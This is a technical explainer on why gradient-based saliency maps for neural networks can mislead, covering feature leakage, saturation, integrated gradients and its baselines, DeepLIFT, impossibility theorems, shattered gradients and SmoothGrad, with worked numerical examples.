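Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of a trained network's gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and the other with the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the second network's test accuracy from the first's. They call the difference DiffROAR, after ROAR, an earlier test that also retrains networks on partly erased images. A positive value means the top-ranked pixels carry more information about the class, and a random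 ranking gives zero on average.

The results varied with the data and the network. For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers but mostly no better than for a random ranking on pictures of clothing. For ResNets, a common type of deep convolutional network, it was negative on two sets of photographs whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the class than those with the largest.

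The test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant information was. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same kind of square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

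Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. But their gradients highlighted both blocks. The researchers suspected that this happened because the digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others, and they called the effect feature leakage. To check, they trained networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and not the uninformative block below it.

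The gradient on the uninformative block still correctly measures sensitivity. A network that has to recognise a digit in either position can respond to small changes in both. But the block contributes almost nothing to the prediction, so its bright pixels are not the evidence for "0".

Leakage can also occur in a linear model. In a simplified version of the data, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. A linear model that adds up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five, so if the third number is the nonzero one, the map marks the other four as strongly as the third.

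Converting the weights into a pattern would not help here, because all five positions are equally related to the class over the whole dataset. Gradient times input picks out the third position only because the others contain zeros, whereas the uninformative block in BlockMNIST isn't blank.

Shah and colleagues prove that a network with a hidden layer can have the same problem, even though its gradient can differ from input to input. They consider an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and data with little noise. At least one of the solutions that separate the two classes by the widest margin has a gradient of equal size at every position that can hold the signal, and zero everywhere else. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution, but networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained on the ten-number data, did weight all five positions equally.

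Results differed for networks with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Their gradients highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST, and their DiffROAR values were positive on all four sets of real images.

The ten-number data suggests a reason. Shah and colleagues allowed the algorithm to change each number by up to 0.35. If the signal is 1, subtracting 0.35 from each of the first five numbers lowers their sum from 1 to −0.75, and the linear model picks the wrong class. To withstand this, a network has to ignore small changes in the empty positions, which makes its gradient there close to zero. The adversarially trained network's gradients did single out the position that held the signal. But adversarial training produces a different network, so it doesn't repair the map of an existing one.

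## Saturation, non-convexity and integrated gradients

A linear model can have suppressors and feature leakage, but its gradient is the same at every input. The gradient of a nonlinear model changes with the input, so the gradient at a photograph can be a very inaccurate measure of how much the pixels contributed, because contributions are measured against a baseline that may be far from the photograph.

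### What a non-convex score takes away

Let S be the score, x the input and x′ the baseline. Together, the features contribute S(x) − S(x′). The gradient's estimate of this total is ∇S(x)·(x − x′), which equals the sum of gradient times input when the baseline is zero. The tangent inequality implies that this estimate is never too low for a convex score and never too high for a concave one. If the score is convex and the estimate is negative, for instance, the input must score lower than the baseline. The inequality doesn't limit the size of the error or determine how to divide the total among the features.

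A score that is neither convex nor concave has neither bound. Take a network with one input and three hidden units:

g(t) = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1) + 2·ReLU(t − 2)

The score is 0 at the baseline, t = 0. As t increases, the score rises to 1 at t = 1, falls back to 0 at t = 2, and then rises again.

| t | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | True contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
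| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The first estimate is 2 too low and has the wrong sign, while the second is 2 too high. One cannot tell from the gradient alone which error to expect.

Properties other than convexity can also make a gradient informative about other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions at other inputs that the prediction at x alone would allow. They prove that, for tabular data, the gradient is informative if its size and rate of change are bounded, but not for differentiable functions in general. For example, adding tiny wiggles to a linear function hardly changes its predictions but can give it any slope at a given point.

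A gradient is also informative about a convex score, since the score can't fall below the tangent plane. An ordinary ReLU network has neither property, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. According to Günther and colleagues, a gradient is also informative if we know it is stable around the input. For a ReLU network, we would need to know how far the input is from the nearest switch, which a saliency map doesn't show.

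There is some evidence that the bending matters in real image classifiers. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021) repeatedly blurred the pixels with small gradients, strengthened the others, and recomputed the gradient. In a photograph with two dogs, the ordinary gradient marked both dogs for "English springer" and for "Border collie", while the recomputed map marked a different dog for each breed. The researchers link such differences to the network's convexity, but show only eight photographs and did not measure curvature. Their map also depends on the altered images, not just the original.

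### Saturation needs only one bend

Saturation is a simpler problem. Consider the score

S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1),

which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the score is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. The features therefore contribute 1 in total, but both gradients at (1, 1) are zero because the score has already reached its maximum.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with this behavior to criticise both gradients and removal tests. Setting either feature alone to zero leaves the score at 1, so removing features one at a time would also suggest that neither matters.

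This function is concave, since it is the smaller of two linear functions. The concave bound holds (the estimate of 0 is below the true contribution of 1), but it helps little. Convex scores can saturate too, so saturation doesn't require a score that is convex in some places and concave in others. For example, ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, although the score there is 1 lower than at zero.

Saturation can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose the network adds 0.01·x₃ to the score above. At (1, 1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0, 0.01). Software usually scales a heatmap to its largest value, so x₃ would be the only visible feature, despite contributing 0.01 of a total score of 1.01.

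### The camera photograph

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier trained on ImageNet. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. The researchers blacked out those areas, and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. When they computed the gradient again on the altered image, most of the pixels with large gradients were still outside the camera.

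The blacked-out areas evidently contributed little to the prediction, at least compared with black. The gradient may still have been right about sensitivity, since small changes to those pixels could have had more effect than small changes to the camera. But a reader who took bright pixels in the saliency map for the evidence would clearly have been misled.

To find out why this happens, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random ImageNet photographs and multiplied the pixels of each by a factor α that rose gradually from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off in all thirty, and in most of them by about α = 0.2. In the camera photograph, the gradients were large at low α and fell mostly on the camera. As α increased, they shrank almost to zero and the area above the camera gained importance.

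Some of this comes from softmax, because the researchers differentiated the probability, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. However, the class scores and the signals in the intermediate layers also levelled off. A flat score along this line means that gradient times input sums to almost zero, either because the individual gradients are tiny or because large positive and negative products cancel. The score curves don't show which is the case.

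Saturation may be less common in other networks. Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input did about as well on handwritten digits as a method designed to avoid saturation, and concluded that saturation is not common there.

### Integrated gradients

That method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Instead of using the gradient only at the input, it averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Feature i gets

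IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average derivative with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) state the method's main property, completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′).

This follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each derivative times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and adding up the changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in score. The result holds even when the score isn't convex or has kinks, as in ReLU networks.

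In the first example, at t = 1.5, the slope of g is 1 for the first two thirds of the line and −1 for the last third. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying by t gives 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5. At t = 2.5, the slope is 1 for the first 40% of the line, −1 for the next 40% and 1 for the last 20%. The average slope is 0.2, and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Both results equal the true contribution.

For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), the line runs through the points (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each feature gets 0.5. If the score includes the term 0.01·x₃, the third feature gets 0.01 and is no longer the brightest.

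Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

With m = 5, only two of the five points in the saturated example have non-zero gradients, so each feature gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, each feature gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with this difference and adding steps if the two don't match.

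Integrated gradients can differ greatly from the plain gradient. Given the words "the shareholders claimed more", a language model assigned a probability of 0.53 to "than" as the next word. Integrated gradients attributed 0.66 to "more", partly offset by negative values for other words, while the gradient for "more" was −0.0009. In a chemistry network, integrated gradients gave several carbon atoms exactly the same attribution although they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which had too few layers to fully combine information about atoms and their bonds.

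They also compared integrated gradients with the gradient on GoogLeNet. On average over 150 photographs, blacking out the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the class probability more than blacking out those the gradient ranked highest. In 82 of 100 other photographs, integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside a box drawn around the object. The first test somewhat favours integrated gradients, because it blacks out pixels and the baseline was also black.

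Integrated gradients does not fix the problems that arise in linear models, so a suppressor variable still receives some of the attribution. With an all-zero baseline, it equals gradient times input in any ReLU network without biases, so it still attributes too much to x₁ in the earlier two-unit network.

### DeepLIFT's finite differences

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call the reference. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit's output differs. In the backward pass, it replaces each ReLU's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. A unit that is off for the actual input can therefore still pass a signal back.

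In the saturated example, the input to the hidden unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at (1, 1), and the unit's output falls from 1 to 0. The change in output divided by the change in input is −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas the slope at (1, 1) is 0. Multiplying this ratio by the remaining weights gives each feature 0.5, the same result as integrated gradients, and takes only one backward pass.

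The disadvantage is that the result can depend on how the network computes its score. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both scores are 1. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats independence from the implementation as a basic requirement for attribution methods. This requirement is less clearly desirable if the goal is to understand the internal computation, but a method meant to explain only the score should meet it.

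Shrikumar and colleagues object that integrated gradients can give no credit to a feature the score depends on. If the score is min(x₁, x₂) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₂ is never the smaller of the two, even though the score would be zero if x₂ were zero. Their RevealCancel rule for DeepLIFT handles positive and negative changes separately and gives each feature 0.5.

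The objection matters in practice when a network has to detect two features together. The researchers trained a network to detect DNA sequences containing two particular patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic form of DeepLIFT sometimes missed the relevance of one pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

### Choosing a baseline

Like gradient times input, integrated gradients gives no credit to a pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, the fur of a black cat therefore gets none, even if the network relied on it.

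Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is near zero. If that photograph were used as the baseline, the map for "elephant" would partly reflect the microscope. They note that an image of random noise also contains no object, so more than one baseline meets their criteria.

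*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that having to choose a baseline is an advantage, because the choice makes the question being asked explicit. It also warns that an average state can be a poor baseline if the physical system never enters it. Similarly, entirely black or uniformly grey images are rare in training data, so the network's score for them may not mean much.

The choice has large effects. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using DiffID, a measure based on inserting and deleting pixels in the order given by the map. Higher values are better:

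| Method | All zeros | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the all-zero baseline with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled the result for ordinary integrated gradients. The other two methods, which change the path from the baseline to the input, were less sensitive to the choice of baseline.

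Expected gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging the results over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that this takes many more passes through the network. The resulting map also shows how the photograph's score differs from the scores of typical training images, rather than from the score of a blank image.

The baseline can also change by accident, so integrated gradients can fail the constant-shift test from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, in which two equivalent networks had different maps of gradient times input. In the saturated example, subtracting 1 from both features turns the input (1, 1) into (0, 0) and the score into min(u₁ + u₂ + 2, 1), where u₁ and u₂ are the new features. A baseline of all zeros now equals the input, so integrated gradients gives both features zero. If the baseline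 shifts too, to (−1, −1), each feature gets 0.5 as before.

Integrated gradients therefore passes the test if the baseline is a particular picture, such as a black image, and fails if the baseline is always the number zero, whatever zero represents. The failure is easy to avoid once someone knows about it, but knowing about it doesn't help them decide whether black is the right baseline.

### Gradients collected along the path

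Averaging along the line also brings in the network's behavior on inputs that nobody asked about. Suppose x₂ is evidence for a class and x₁ can veto it:

S = ReLU(x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 1))

At (3, 1), x₁ completely blocks x₂ and the score is 0, so setting x₂ to zero changes nothing. But in darker versions of the input, x₁ is too small to block x₂, so the gradients there are not zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₂ a share of 0.5 and x₁ a share of −0.5. These sum to the correct total of 0, and one could defend them as evidence and counter-evidence, but a map of absolute values would make x₂ look as important as x₁.

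The attributions also depend on the choice of path. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 before x₂ gives x₁ all the credit, and the opposite order gives it all to x₂. Both attributions satisfy completeness, as does the equal split from the straight-line path, so completeness can't determine which path is right.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. The proof covers only methods that use a single path. Averaging over every order in which the features could change also treats interchangeable features equally, but it can give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), averaging gives each feature 0.5, while the straight line gives everything to x₁. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

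Noise is a more practical concern. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* argues that gradients in deep networks are volatile, so integrating along a single fixed path can accumulate noise and produce speckled maps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several alternatives. Blur-IG moves through progressively blurred versions of the image, Guided IG favours points where the gradients are low, and IDGI weights each step by squared gradients to suppress noise. The spectral method in the table adds coarse structure before fine detail.

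The spectral method had the best average in its developers' own test, though Guided IG did slightly better with the average-colour baseline. A high score on such a test is useful evidence of how a method performs when pixels are removed in that particular way. Researchers still have to choose a baseline and path, and Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting both along with the map.

### The impossibility theorems

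Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make the strongest theoretical criticism in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which *PNAS* published in 2024. They ask whether a feature's attribution shows how the model responds when that feature changes, such as whether a higher credit score would raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorem has two further conditions:

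- The feature can vary in an interval around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that interval.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behavior near the input that one wants to test for, it must include the models that behave this way there and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere.

ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition when the behavior is piecewise linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, some model can combine any behavior near the input with any number as the feature's attribution. A test that uses only the attribution therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing. Its worst-case rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

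At t = 1.5, the function g and the linear score t/3 both have an attribution of 0.5. With only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness must give this value. But raising t from there lowers g and raises t/3, so an attribution of 0.5 doesn't show whether raising t will raise or lower the score.

The value 0.5 is still the correct contribution in both cases, but the theorem rules out reading it as a sensitivity. The plain gradient does distinguish the two functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to small enough changes. The theorem is about what one can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

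The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions are more reliable on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They then checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the model's response and whether it would be unusually large. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were sometimes much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

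The plain gradient's guarantee for tiny changes therefore helped little when pixels changed moderately. The experiment provides less evidence about whole regions, which people usually look at in a heatmap, although the theorem also covers groups of features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that if equally good models rely on correlated features differently, no complete ranking of the features can be both faithful and stable.

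Bilodeau and colleagues do propose a way forward, although *Sum-of-Parts* also objects that they offer no clear one. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs. If the score can't change too steeply, this method comes with a guarantee, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond to a 5% change in those pixels, with no false alarms.

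## Noisy and unstable gradients

Gradient maps of photographs usually look like scattered dots. Some bright pixels lie on the object, but many are spread over the background, and neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour can get very different values. Part of the problem is how software draws the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, so a heatmap scaled to the largest value may be almost entirely black. They cap the values at the 99th percentile to avoid this. The capped maps are still speckled, and one likely reason is that the network's score rises and falls with very small changes to the image.

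### A zigzag in the score

One example is the score S = x₁ + z(x₂), where both features range from 0 to 1 and z is a zigzag. As x₂ increases, z rises from 0 to 0.01 with a slope of 5, falls back to 0 with a slope of −5, and repeats. Each rise or fall spans 0.002 in x₂.

At almost every input, the gradient is either (1, 5) or (1, −5). In a map of absolute values, x₂ is therefore five times as bright as x₁, although x₂ can never move the score by more than 0.01 and x₁ can move it by 1. The table starts from the input (0.2, 0.101), where the gradient is (1, 5):

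| Change to the input | Gradient's prediction | Actual change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ rises by 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| x₂ rises by 1/255 | 0.0196 | −0.0004 |
| x₂ rises by 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The smallest step between two brightness levels in an ordinary image file is 1/255, and the gradient's prediction is already wrong at that distance.

Suppressors, feature leakage and saturation can all occur when the score is convex, but this failure can't. Along any line, the slope of a convex function never decreases. If the slope in x₂ is 5, raising x₂ by 0.5 therefore raises the score by at least 2.5. For a concave score, lowering x₂ by 0.5 lowers the score by at least 2.5. In both cases a steep slope means the feature has a large effect in at least one direction, as long as it can change far enough in that direction. The zigzag is neither convex nor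 concave, so its slope can be steep even when changing the feature has little effect on the score.

### Many linear pieces

A ReLU network can produce such a zigzag with very few units. Consider a layer that computes

T(t) = 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5).

As t goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding this output into a second layer of the same kind gives two peaks instead of one, and every further layer doubles the number of linear pieces and their steepness. Nine layers, with 18 ReLUs in total, produce 512 pieces with slopes of 512 and −512. Multiplying the output by 0.01 gives a zigzag of height 0.01 with slopes of about 5 and −5. A network with a single hidden layer would need about 500 units to produce the same zigzag.

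The gradient jumps at every boundary between pieces, and Samek and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of these jumps grows exponentially with depth.

Trained networks may be far from the worst case, but there is some evidence that their gradients also change quickly. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph in small steps towards a noisy copy that a person couldn't tell apart from the original. The network classified the image correctly at every step, yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest value in the map. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

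### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how depth affects these jumps in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). They built randomly weighted networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with unrelated values even at inputs only about 0.016 apart. The derivative of a 50-layer network with skip connections fell between these two patterns. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer.

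Balduzzi and colleagues also derived how strongly the gradients at two different inputs correlate. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every ReLU is on. They assume that each input turns on half of the ReLUs in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Each layer then halves the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, so after L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ. With skip connections it is (3/4)ᴸ, which also shrinks exponentially, but more slowly:

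| Layers | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Practical networks with skip connections do much better than this because they also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer. The correlation then falls only as about 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds to the signal that bypasses it. For 100 layers, the researchers calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1.

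They found the same pattern in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Without skip connections, the similarities between gradients for different photographs quickly disappeared as depth increased, but with skip connections they were still visible at 50 layers.

All of this applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. They were also trying to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, not why saliency maps are noisy. The formulas compare typical pairs of different inputs, so they don't show how quickly a map changes between two nearly identical photographs.

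### Other explanations for the dots

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, list three explanations that other researchers had proposed:

- The dots are truthful, because the network really does rely on scattered pixels.
- The gradient jumps between linear pieces, so the dots reflect meaningless local variations.
- The score is saturated, so pixels that matter have small gradients.

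Kim and colleagues object that researchers had not rigorously tested these ideas before building many new methods on them. They propose instead that saliency maps are noisy because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If a background feature makes the input of a ReLU positive, the ReLU passes it on, and the backward signal can return along the same route.

To test whether the dots in saliency maps mark pixels that matter to the classification, researchers replaced a 10-by-10 corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Its accuracy hardly changed. The patch carried no information about the class, but the gradients there were not zero. In the version they measured, every image had the same patch.

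This shows that the bright pixels are not evidence for the class, but the gradient may still measure sensitivity correctly. Since the patch never varied, nothing in training taught the network to ignore changes to it. The same thing happens in a linear classifier. If a pixel has the value 0.3 in every training image, a weight of 10 adds 3 to every score, and the bias can cancel it. Training then does little to remove the weight, so the pixel stays bright in the gradient map. This kind of noise therefore doesn't require a non-convex score, or even a ReLU.

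In another experiment, Kim and colleagues marked the object in 100 images and switched off parts of the network's feature maps. Switching off object parts reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off background parts. Yet when the researchers compared the feature maps by eye, background and object seemed to be retained about equally. They also followed the backward signal through Inception v4, a large ImageNet classifier. The signal on the background was small in the later layers but grew as it was multiplied through successive layers back to the pixels.

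Their remedy, RectGrad, multiplies each unit's output by its incoming gradient and passes the gradient on only if the product is large enough. They tested it with ROAR, which erases the pixels a map ranks highest and then retrains the network, so lower accuracy means a better map. Average accuracy was 0.557 for the plain gradient and 0.556 for a random ranking, so the plain gradient was no better than random by this measure. RectGrad had the best result, but only slightly, at 0.539. It did much better when the researchers erased the lowest-ranked pixels instead. These results support the remedy more than the explanation, because discarding weak signals could reduce noise from several causes.

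The explanations are also compatible. Leftover sensitivity can explain why background pixels have nonzero gradients, and jumps between linear pieces can explain why the gradient differs so much between neighbouring pixels and between similar photographs.

### Measuring how grainy a map is

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the role of ReLU's sharp bend more directly. They needed a number for how grainy a map is. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad ones (low frequencies) to very fine ones (high frequencies). They apply it to the map's width and height and calculate the expected frequency

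EF = ∫ ω P(ω) dω,

where ω is the frequency and P(ω) is the power of the map's patterns at that frequency. Fine grain gives a high value and smooth patches give a low one. They first convert the map's values to ranks, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate the result.

The researchers then trained networks in which a smoother function, softplus, replaces ReLU:

softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βt)).

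(This β is not the scaling factor from the study of shattered gradients.) The larger β is, the sharper the bend at zero and the closer the function is to ReLU. On four sets of images, with ten training runs for each setting, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose with β. In one comparison on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, it was 0.390 for a ReLU network and 0.202 for a softplus network with β = 0.9. (The values are in units of 10⁻⁴ and only make sense relative to each other.)

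This is good evidence that the sharp bends in ReLU networks cause some of the graininess, because the networks were otherwise the same and training stopped at a set accuracy. The number of layers, however, had little effect on how much fine detail the maps contained, so the strong effect of depth in untrained networks may not carry over to trained ones.

### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point depends on which tiny linear piece the photograph happens to lie in, averaging over many pieces should help. Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad for this purpose. It works as follows:

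1. Choose a noise level σ, usually 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values.
2. Make n copies of the photograph and add independent random noise from a normal distribution to every pixel value.
3. Compute the input gradient for each copy.
4. Average the n gradients pixel by pixel.

As a formula, where εₖ is the noise in copy k,

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n.

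Smilkov and colleagues saw little further improvement in the maps beyond 50 copies.

With enough copies, this average is the exact gradient of another function, as Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove. Define the blurred score S̄(x) as the average of S(x + ε) over all possible noise. If the photograph changes by a tiny amount, every noisy copy changes by the same amount. The change in the average score is therefore the average of the changes, which gives

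∇S̄(x) = average of ∇S(x + ε).

In the zigzag example with σ = 0.1, the noise spreads x₂ over about a hundred rises and falls. Half of the slopes are 5 and half are −5, so they average to 0, while the slope in x₁ is always 1. The blurred score is x₁ + 0.005, and its gradient is (1, 0), as it should be.

Fifty copies are not enough to get this result reliably. The average of 50 slopes that are each 5 or −5 has a standard deviation of 5/√50, or about 0.7, so x₂ often still looks nearly as important as x₁, and in about 12% of runs it looks more important. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take 2,500 copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a general bound of this form, in which the number of copies needed grows with the square of the ratio of the largest gradient to the acceptable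 error, but only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. Their experiments needed fewer copies than the theory requires.

The gradients must also keep their signs until they are averaged. If software takes the absolute value of each copy's gradient first, x₂ gets a value of 5 however many copies there are, and the result is no longer the gradient of the blurred score. Smilkov and colleagues recommend showing absolute values for ImageNet photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. In the zigzag example, taking the absolute value after averaging does no harm.

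Agarwal and colleagues also show that SmoothGrad gives the same result, on average, as a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the network's scores on the noisy copies. The value for each pixel is

SGᵢ = cov(S, xᵢ)/σ²,

where cov is the covariance across the noisy copies. This formula implies a guarantee that the plain gradient lacks. If a feature can never move the score by more than h, its covariance with the score is at most hσ/2, so its SmoothGrad value is at most h/(2σ). For x₂ in the zigzag, that limit is 0.05.

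A linear score has the same gradient at every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad leaves the gradient unchanged. It therefore doesn't correct the saliency that a linear model's gradient gives to suppressor variables, or to a constant pixel with leftover weight.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad mostly by eye. Across 200 random images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledged that the improvement may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

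### Is the blurred score still the model?

Wang and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as the gradient of "a different model". Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The blurred zigzag is more useful for learning how the score responds to moderate changes in brightness, because the original gradient of 5 is wrong for any such change.

But the small zigzags can also be a real property of the network. VGG-16 takes images of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. If each pixel had its own zigzag of height 0.01, changing every pixel by at most 0.002 could move the score by up to about 500. Samek and colleagues explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to change the output, partly by many small effects adding up in this way. SmoothGrad averages away this sensitivity, which is visible in the plain gradient. A SmoothGrad map also can't be used to tell the zigzag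 network from one that computes x₁ + 0.005 and has no such weakness.

The noisy copies may also be unlike anything the network was trained on. A black pixel already has the lowest valid value, zero, so half of its noisy values fall below the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add their own noise to the map. It measures this by the probability that a sample falls outside the valid range, and reports values of up to 12.6% in a simple experiment.

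NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights rather than to the input, so its map is an average over many slightly different networks. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes NoiseGrad as similar to SmoothGrad, and FusionGrad as a combination of the two.

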